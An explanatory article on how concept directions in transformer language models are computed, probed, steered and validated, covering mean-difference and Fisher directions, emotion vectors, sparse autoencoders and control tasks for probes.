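# Linear Probing and Concept Directions in the Late Middle Layers of Transformer Language Models

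## What it means for a concept to be a direction in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and at each layer it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Researchers have found that abstract properties of a text, such as its sentiment or the language it is in, often correspond to directions in this space, meaning that the more strongly a property is present, the further the activation lies along that property's direction. A researcher who has found such a concept direction can use it to estimate from an activation how strongly the concept is present. Adding the direction to the activation while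 the model runs can also change what the model writes.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The large version of GPT-2 examined in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a table assigns each one a vector of 1,600 numbers. If every word in the unfinished sentence "She opened the letter and burst into" is one token, the model starts with seven vectors. It will use the last one, at "into", to predict the next word, but that vector does not yet contain any information about the letter or anyone opening it.

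The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 48 of them in this model. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP, which works on every position separately. A block leaves the incoming vector in place and adds its own result to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is the vector after block l, and h_0 is the token's entry in the table. The formula is for one position and leaves out the earlier positions that the attention layer also draws on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream with a linear map and writes to it by addition, so at any point the stream is the sum of h_0 and everything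 the layers have added. If one layer writes a vector for "correspondence" and another writes one for "strong emotion", both remain in the sum until a later layer subtracts them.

The same paper points out that the coordinates of the residual stream are not special. If we rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it accordingly, the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. This is a reason to look for concepts along arbitrary directions rather than in individual coordinates.

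After the last block comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row w_i for each token i in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector h_L by a row gives that token's score, or logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities (most models also rescale the vector just before this step):

P(token i) = exp(w_i · h_L) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_L)

With only three candidates, "tears", "laughter" and "flames", and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

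### Measuring along a direction

The dot in w_i · h_L denotes the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Nearly all work on concept directions uses it. For example, suppose an activation is h = (2, 1, 2) and a direction for sadness is v = (3, 0, 4). Their dot product is 2·3 + 1·0 + 2·4 = 14. Dividing by the length of v, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the projection, 14/5 = 2.8, which is how far h extends along v. Dividing by the length of h as well, which is 3, gives the cosine similarity, 14/15 ≈ 0.93. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

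The activation from a more cheerful text, (2, 1, −1), has a projection on v of only 0.4 and a cosine of 0.16. A rule that labels a text sad when the projection exceeds 1.5 would classify both texts correctly, and such a rule is a simple linear probe. Steering adds a multiple of v scaled to length 1, which is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding twice this vector to h gives (3.2, 1, 3.6), whose projection is 4.8. Ablating the direction subtracts 2.8 times the same vector from the original h. This leaves (0.32, 1, −0.24), which has a projection of zero, and doesn't change the part of h at right angles to v.

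In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.05 of zero 95% of the time. A cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable in three dimensions, but here it is far larger than expected by chance. The space also has room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix is designed for the final vector, but the vectors in the middle of the network have the same number of entries, so a researcher can multiply them by it too. nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. In later layers, the top-scoring tokens tended to have the right part of speech or register, and after that they came closer to the final prediction. For a text that began "model with 175", "million" scored highest in the middle layers, but the final prediction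 was a comma (the true continuation was "billion"). The convergence is not always gradual. When a text repeated a phrase about plasma, "plasma" became the top-scoring token only in the very last layers.

A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, in which case the logit lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist's explanation for why the lens works is that each block only adds to what is already there, which tends to keep the layers in a shared set of coordinates, and that the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But the coordinates are not perfectly shared. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and proposes a trained correction. So if the lens doesn't show a concept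 at an early layer, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent there.

Researchers also apply the logit lens to concept directions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed them through the unembedding matrix. The vector for "desperate" raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the vector for "sad" raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

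### Word analogies and the first probes

The idea that meaning might lie along directions is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks that gave each word a single fixed vector, and used arithmetic on these vectors to answer analogy questions. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen", if the words in the question are excluded. On a test of nearly 20,000 such questions, one of their models got 55% of the semantic ones and 59% of the syntactic ones exactly right. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included the question words in the search and found that in 93% of cases the nearest word was the one the arithmetic had started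 from, such as "king" instead of "queen". With the question words excluded, the arithmetic scored 60% in that study's main test, against 24% for a method that ignored the offset and took the starting word's nearest neighbour. The consistent offsets were real, but weaker than the "king" and "queen" example suggests.

Linear probing of the hidden layers of deep networks starts with *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They froze a trained image classifier and fitted a separate linear classifier, softmax(W h_k + b), to the activation h_k at each layer k to predict the image's label. They compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because the probes measure the layers without affecting them. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after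 the last. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract. Likewise, when a linear probe fails on a language model, the concept may still be present in a form the probe can't detect.

### The linear representation hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally states the hypothesis that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. One way to formalize this, given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), is to assign each concept C_i its own vector c_i and write the activation as their sum, h = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n. This fits the way layers build up the residual stream by addition, but addition alone doesn't imply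 it, since the vectors the layers add could encode concepts in a more complicated way.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they doubt that all of these are about the same thing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, on which models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. Researchers have already found exceptions to the strong version; some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to disprove, because a defender can always reply that an exception was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to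 a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They give the example of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%, so whether the representation counts as linear depends on how the researcher describes the disc.

### Reading, changing and using

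Even for a fixed model, layer and feature, "the model represents sadness as a direction" can mean three things. It can mean that a linear function of the activation predicts whether the text is sad. It can mean that adding a vector in that direction to the activation makes the model's output sadder. Or it can mean that the model, running normally, uses that direction when sadness is relevant to what comes next.

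Even in a toy model, predicting a concept, changing the output, and being used by the model to track the concept are separate properties of a direction. Suppose the first and third coordinates of a three-number activation both rise when a text is sad, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the third coordinate will predict sadness perfectly, but adding to that coordinate won't change the output. Suppose also that the second coordinate has the same value for every ordinary text, but the unembedding row for "tears" gives it a large weight. Adding enough to it will make the model output "tears" repeatedly, but the model can't be using it to track sadness, because it doesn't vary between sad texts and other ordinary texts.

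Each claim needs its own test. To test whether a concept can be read from a direction, the researcher fits a linear probe to activations from labelled texts and checks it on new texts, preferably of a different kind. To test whether adding the direction changes the model's output, the researcher compares outputs with and without the added vector, includes random vectors of the same length as a control, and checks that unrelated features of the output don't change. Whether the model itself uses the direction is the hardest to establish. The natural test is to remove the direction from activations on ordinary text, or replace its value with one the model produced on another text, and see whether the behaviour that depends on the concept changes to match.

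Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between how a model forms a representation and how it uses it, and stress that probing alone cannot establish use. Park and colleagues prove that the directions for reading and changing a concept correspond under a specially chosen "causal inner product", but their proof covers only the vector just before the unembedding matrix.

In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that their vectors tracked the intended emotions. Projections shifted when the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. They then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Projections on the "blissful" vector correlated with an activity's score (r = 0.71). Adding that vector while the model processed an activity raised the score by 212 points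 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose projections best tracked preference also changed it most when added (r = 0.85). This is some evidence that the model uses these directions, and stronger evidence than a steering result alone. But the added vectors were half as long as a typical residual-stream activation, which may well be a larger change than ordinary text produces, and removing the directions would test their use more directly.

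### Depth and the late middle layers

Models differ in their number of layers, so we describe a layer's position by its depth, a fraction that runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The late middle layers are those at a depth of roughly 0.5 to 0.75, which means blocks 24 to 36 in the 48-block GPT-2 and 14 to 21 in a 28-block model. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28, a depth of 0.54.

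Papers draw the borders differently, largely because they measure different things. One uses where a probe is most accurate, another where steering has the most effect, and neither result has to match a division based on what the layers contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude models, divides the layers by their contents and finds a middle band from a depth of about 0.38 to 0.92, more than half the network. It samples only 25 evenly spaced layers, which the paper says makes the borders look sharper than they are, and in some models the change is gradual.

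In Alain and Bengio's image networks, the probes kept improving almost to the last layer instead of peaking in the middle. But those probes predicted the same label the network was trained to output. A language model is trained to output the next token, so representing sadness is useful only if it helps predict that token, such as "tears". Existing theory mostly concerns the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why linear structure in language models so often looks clearest in the intermediate layers.

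## How a concept direction is computed from example texts

To compute a direction for a concept such as fear, a researcher collects texts that express it and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. A short formula turns the two groups of activations into a vector, which the researcher tests on new texts. The choice of texts matters as much as the formula, because any systematic difference between the two groups of texts, intended or not, goes into the vector.

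### Choosing the texts

If the frightening texts are all about burglaries and the others are all about gardening, the resulting vector will separate burglary from gardening, and we can't tell from the calculation how much of it concerns fear. The usual remedy is to use the same topics in both groups. Suppose an activation is roughly the sum of a part due to the concept, a part due to the topic and some random variation. If both groups have the same number of texts on each topic, the average topic part is the same in both and cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

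Language models now write many of the example texts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods that detect and steer concepts, uses 72 training responses that contain each concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 that don't, written by the Gemma model under study. Because different models wrote the two groups, a direction computed from them may partly separate GPT-4o mini's style from Gemma's. The test set partly guards against this by including "hard negatives", texts by GPT-4o mini that use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of rivers, a hard negative might be about a bank that lends money. A probe that had learned to recognize only the author or the vocabulary would give these texts high scores too.

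### Choosing the token and the layer

A text of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at every layer, and most methods need one per text. Many researchers use the activation at the last token, because it can draw on everything before it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made this activation more informative by placing each text inside a question. For happiness, they asked the model to consider the amount of happiness in the text and ended the prompt with "The amount of happiness is". To predict the next word, the model has to estimate the amount. They found that giving the model a strongly emotional text without such a question did not guarantee a clear response.

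One alternative is to average over many tokens, which suits stories where the emotion is spread over a whole paragraph. Another is to score every token and keep the highest score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared keeping the highest score with reading the last token. The last token separated the classes better for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tried.

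Most researchers compute a separate vector at each layer. If they then report only the layer with the best test score, that score will be somewhat too high, since the best of 40 noisy results is partly luck. They can avoid this by using a separate set of texts to choose the layer, or by choosing it in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

The simplest formula subtracts the average activation without the concept, μ₀, from the average activation with it, μ₁:

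Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

The mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and how the coordinates vary together:

w = S⁻¹ Δμ

Of all directions, this one gives the largest separation between the two classes relative to the spread within them.

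In a simple example with two-coordinate activations, the concept raises the first coordinate by 2 on average and the second by 1, so Δμ = (2, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying by S⁻¹ therefore divides each entry of Δμ by the corresponding variance, so the Fisher discriminant is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

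To compare the two directions as probes, we can compute the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, this depends only on d′, the distance between the average scores divided by their standard deviation:

d′ = (w · Δμ) / √(wᵀSw), AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and the √2 appears because the difference between two random scores has twice the variance of one score. For the mean difference, the average scores are 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 apart and the variance is 2²·4 + 1²·0.25 = 16.25, so d′ is 1.24 and the AUROC is 0.81. For the Fisher discriminant, the average scores are also 0.5·2 + 4·1 = 5 apart, but the variance is only 0.5²·4 + 4²·0.25 = 5, so d′ is 2.24 and the AUROC is 0.94.

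The two directions are 56 degrees apart because only the Fisher discriminant accounts for the spread within each class. The mean difference runs from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, mostly along the first coordinate. But the first coordinate is a poor guide to the class of a single text, because its shift of 2 is only one standard deviation. The Fisher discriminant weights the second coordinate more heavily because its shift of 1 is two standard deviations.

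When coordinates are correlated, the Fisher discriminant can give weight to a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, if Δμ = (1, 0), both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it shares most of its random variation with the first, so subtracting it cancels noise. This raises the AUROC from 0.76, using the first coordinate alone, to 0.88. A large probe weight on a coordinate is therefore not evidence that the concept affects it.

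In a real model, S has several thousand rows and columns, and researchers usually have fewer texts than that. The estimated S then has no inverse. A standard solution is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w_λ = (S + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

A very large λ makes all the variances practically equal, so the result is practically the mean-difference direction, while a small λ leaves most of the correction in place. In the first example above, setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, gives the direction (0.33, 0.42) and an AUROC of 0.87. Adding λ only makes the direction worse in that example because we know S exactly, but some λ is necessary when the estimate of S is noisy.

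Sadeghi and Becker varied λ over six orders of magnitude for truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. On held-out texts, probes worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. This is a strong argument for correcting for the covariance when the goal is only to read a concept from activations, although the best direction for steering can be different.

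### Logistic regression and principal components

Logistic regression doesn't compute averages or covariances. It models the probability that a text contains the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p over texts with the concept and −log(1 − p) over texts without it. The fitted w is the direction.

With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant if both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance S. The logarithm of the odds is then the difference of two quadratic expressions in h. Their quadratic terms are identical and cancel, which leaves Δμᵀ S⁻¹ h plus a constant. With fewer texts than dimensions, the two methods can differ. Many different w may then separate the training texts perfectly, and as Sadeghi and Becker point out, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty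 on large weights tends toward the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends on the few texts nearest the boundary instead of on the class averages.

Zou and colleagues took another route, which became the best-known early recipe for concept directions in language models. They formed pairs of activations, subtracted one from the other, and scaled each difference δ to length 1. Their "reading vector" is the first principal component of these differences, the direction v of length 1 along which they vary most:

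v = the unit vector that maximizes the variance of v · δ

The order within the pairs is random because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average. If every difference were "with the concept" minus "without it", this step would remove the direction the researcher is looking for. But random order makes the sign of v arbitrary, so researchers need some labels to determine which end stands for the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes projections correlate positively with the labels.

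The method finds the direction of whatever causes most of the variation between the paired texts, so it works well when that is the concept. In the first two-dimensional example, pairing one text from each class in random order and skipping the scaling to length 1 gives a first principal component of about (1, 0.18). This direction is even closer to the noisy first coordinate than the mean difference is, and its AUROC is 0.78.

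### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues used a version of the mean difference for 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a flight delay or a neighbour who wants to install a fence, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his gaming console to a pawn shop and sees what looks like his grandmother's ring for sale.

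They then ran the model on the stories and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over the stories for emotion e gives μ_e. From this they subtracted the mean over all the emotions:

v_e = μ_e − (1/171) Σ_j μ_j

The stories for each emotion cover the same topics, so subtracting the average across all emotions removes most of what the stories have in common, including their topics and the fact that they are stories. The vector for "afraid" therefore points toward fear from the average emotion, not from the absence of emotion. The 171 vectors add up to zero, and changing the list of emotion words would change all of them a little.

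The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help, with no emotional content and no pleasantries, and computed the principal components p_1, p_2, … of the activations on them. They kept as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and removed these components from each emotion vector:

v_e (cleaned) = v_e − Σ_k (v_e · p_k) p_k

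This step is ablation applied to the vector instead of to an activation. For example, if angry stories contain more short sentences, and sentence length also varies a lot among neutral dialogues, the step should remove much of the influence of sentence length. It will also remove any part of an emotion that lies along the same components. In Claude, the step mainly reduced fluctuations from token to token, and the qualitative findings were the same without it.

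Other researchers have repeated the method on models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to compute vectors at layer 31 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B. The cleaning step removed 18% of the variance in these vectors. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses a smaller dataset, with 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, and takes the activations from layer 21 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

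### Checking the emotion vectors

The first check is whether the stories depict the right emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions but didn't report how many passed. Hollowell did the same with the new stories and judged that 298 of the 300 clearly depicted the intended emotion. None used the banned word. One of the two that failed was meant to show someone perplexed but showed guilt instead. Hollowell was the only judge, but the result gives little reason to doubt the labels.

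In the logit-lens test described earlier, the vectors mostly raised the scores of fitting words, but the words whose scores fell the most are also informative. The "calm" vector lowered "desperate", and the "proud" vector lowered "worse" and "blamed". Some results look like noise, such as the "angry" vector lowering "postpon". The test measures only a vector's direct effect on the output, so a vector that only promoted emotional vocabulary would also pass.

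A harder test uses messages that imply an emotion without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve, including one from someone whose dog of fourteen years has died and another from someone with a nearly dead phone who hears a break-in. They measured the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, and it generally had a high cosine similarity with the vector for the intended emotion. But the "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages. The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to reply with empathy. If that is right, the activations at this token partly reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

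These messages still use different words. To rule out simple reactions to vocabulary, the researchers wrote templates in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and varied X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. Since the other words stay the same, the shift in projections mentioned earlier must come from something the model computes from the number. A single template couldn't distinguish a response to danger from a response to large numbers, so the test needs several templates, ideally including some where a larger number is better.

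Hollowell's results suggest more caution about what the emotion vectors contain, because the input embeddings, the vectors in the model's token table, already contained much of the same structure. In the embeddings, the main axis of the emotion vectors correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. A story written without the word "afraid" can still contain "trembling" and "scream", and averaging the embeddings of such words is enough to place fear near terror and far from joy. The later layers contribute much more to the second axis, whose correlation with ratings of arousal, or how agitated an emotion is, rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31.

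Another common check is to look at the tokens where a vector is most active. In Hollowell's study, at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak was on that word only 6.1% of the time. The single most active token is therefore a poor guide to a vector's meaning. The vector may still be sound, since a model may store information about a passage at a punctuation mark.

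Hollowell also found that emotions with similar vectors tend to be active on the same tokens of ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the projections on any two vectors would equal their cosine similarity, even if the vectors had nothing to do with emotion.

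The results also depend on which model wrote the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) computed vectors in two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. The main axis matched human ratings of pleasantness whichever model had written the stories, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 at the best layer. For arousal, the highest correlations were 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories but 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's. They used nine stories per emotion, so chance differences between stories cancel out far less than in an average over 1,200 stories. But both models gave better results with Gemma's stories, which suggests that those stories expressed arousal more clearly.

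### Directions found without labels

All of these methods except the principal component need a researcher to name the concept and label the texts. A model may also represent many concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition, but the overlap makes unknown concepts harder to find.

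A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts, a, b and c, if their vectors are spaced 120 degrees apart. If only a is present, at strength 1, the projection of the activation on a is 1 and its projections on b and c are −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. But if all three concepts are present at strength 1, their vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

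Superposition works only if few concepts are active at a time, though more can be active when there are more dimensions. For random directions in 1,600 dimensions, 20 other active concepts of strength 1 typically change the reading of a concept by about √20/√1600 ≈ 0.11. With 1,600 others active, the error is typically about 1, as large as the signal.

Sparse autoencoders exploit this sparsity. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This one receives an activation h, computes a strength f_i for each direction in a large dictionary, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of those directions:

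f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary has more entries than h has coordinates, and each column of W_dec is one of its directions, usually with its length fixed at 1. In the classic version, training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

averaged over a very large number of activations from ordinary text. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many directions, or large amounts of them, to rebuild it.

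The second term is needed to choose between sets of strengths that rebuild an activation equally well. In the example with three vectors in a plane, a + b + c = 0, so the activation a can also be written as 2a + b + c. The first version has a penalty of λ and the second a penalty of 4λ. The penalty also makes all the strengths too small. If h consists of one dictionary direction at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. Some newer autoencoders, including the ones Wu and colleagues tested, replace ReLU with a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

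Each dictionary entry provides two directions. Researchers use its row in W_enc for reading, since it determines how strongly an activation triggers the entry, and its column in W_dec for steering, since the entry adds that direction to the rebuilt activation. The two can point different ways because a good reading direction has to cancel interference from other concepts, which is also why the Fisher discriminant can differ from the mean difference.

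The entries have no names, so another language model usually writes a description of each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. A researcher looking for a particular concept can also pick the entry with the highest AUROC on a few labelled texts, but the dictionary may not contain a good match. The training loss depends on how accurate and sparse the reconstruction is, not on whether the entries match human concepts, and there is no list of the model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, autoencoder entries detected concepts less well than the mean difference.

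### Feature learning across several layers

The labelled methods so far all assume that a linear formula can detect the concept. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, drop this assumption for detection but still end up with directions. At each layer, they first train a nonlinear predictor f that labels a new activation according to its similarity to the training activations h_i:

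f(h) = Σ_i α_i K_M(h, h_i), K_M(h, h_i) = exp(−√((h − h_i)ᵀ M (h − h_i)) / s)

The constant s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines which directions count toward the distance. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. After fitting the weights α_i, the method computes the gradient ∇f at every training activation, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. It then updates M to the average of these gradients multiplied by themselves:

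M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ

The method repeats both steps several times, so that distances depend more and more on the directions that matter for the concept. The concept vector for that layer is the top eigenvector of the final M, which is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average. If f were linear, with f(h) = w · h, the gradient would be w everywhere, M would be wwᵀ, and the top eigenvector would be w scaled to length 1. The procedure thus extends linear probing to predictors whose gradient varies with h.

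To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues project the activations at every layer onto that layer's concept vectors and train a final predictor on all the projections. This helps if different layers contain different evidence, but the detector then combines directions from every layer instead of using a single direction at a single layer. To steer the model, they add each layer's concept vector to the activations at that layer.

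On HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains invented information, the pooled feature-learning detector was only slightly more accurate than logistic regression. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the detector was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for logistic regression pooled in the same way and 92.8% for logistic regression at its best single layer. The principal-component method of Zou and colleagues got 77.3%. The detector's lead over logistic regression was larger when directions learned from question answering were used to detect invented information more generally. The pooled feature-learning detector reached 83.7%, pooled logistic regression 81.8%, and single-layer logistic regression 71.0%. Much of the advantage therefore came from pooling the layers, which also works with linear probes.

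A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that it covered 512 concepts, and that finding the patterns for a concept and steering toward it took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The concepts include fears, moods, places, kinds of experts and the personas of particular people. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a training set for "conspiracy theorist" with 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that aren't. Such a set is easy to make, but if the two halves also differ in topic or tone, a more flexible predictor will learn that difference too.

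## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A linear probe can label 99% of texts correctly even if the model does not represent the concept. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training texts perfectly even when the labels are random. On new texts, it can score well by relying on something that tends to accompany the concept, such as certain words or the layout of the prompt. Even if the probe does detect the concept, the model may not use it.

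### Fitting random labels

Suppose we record 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and label every one +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. If H is the matrix with one activation per row and y is the list of labels, any direction w that satisfies

H w = y

gives every text its correct label. This is a system of 1,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the system has infinitely many solutions for every possible y. Perfect accuracy on these 1,000 texts would therefore tell us nothing about the concept.

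Larger sets fall under a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 and that *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies to neural networks. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of two-class labellings that a linear probe can reproduce is

2 Σ_{k=0}^{d} C(N−1, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. In a plane, a straight line can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which diagonally opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can reproduce every labelling of up to 4,097 points and half of the labellings of 8,194. Beyond that, the share quickly drops toward zero.

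Real activations are often separable too. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a way of fitting linear probes, reports results for six datasets at 28 layers each. In 152 of the 168 cases, a linear classifier made no errors on the training texts.

A probe should at least be accurate on texts it was not trained on. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 activations from models that process both images and text. Probes trained on these labels did not exceed 53% accuracy on held-out examples at any layer, while probes for whether the model had received the image reached at least 99%.

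### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorizing words can still raise a probe's accuracy on held-out texts, because the same words occur in them. For example, a probe for parts of speech could learn separately that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then label most words in new sentences correctly, even if the activations contained only each word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

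selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The experiments used ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random tags right, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe could memorize arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are poor evidence of anything in ELMo. This is a strong argument for linear probes, though 71.2% on random tags is still a lot of memorization.

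Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, and possibly trivial, because it always gives a word the same tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that adds a trained prompt to the model scored 74% on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the control wrongly assumes the representation can't help with random tags, because it helps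 any probe that can recover the word. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing similar probes than for measuring how much a model has learned.

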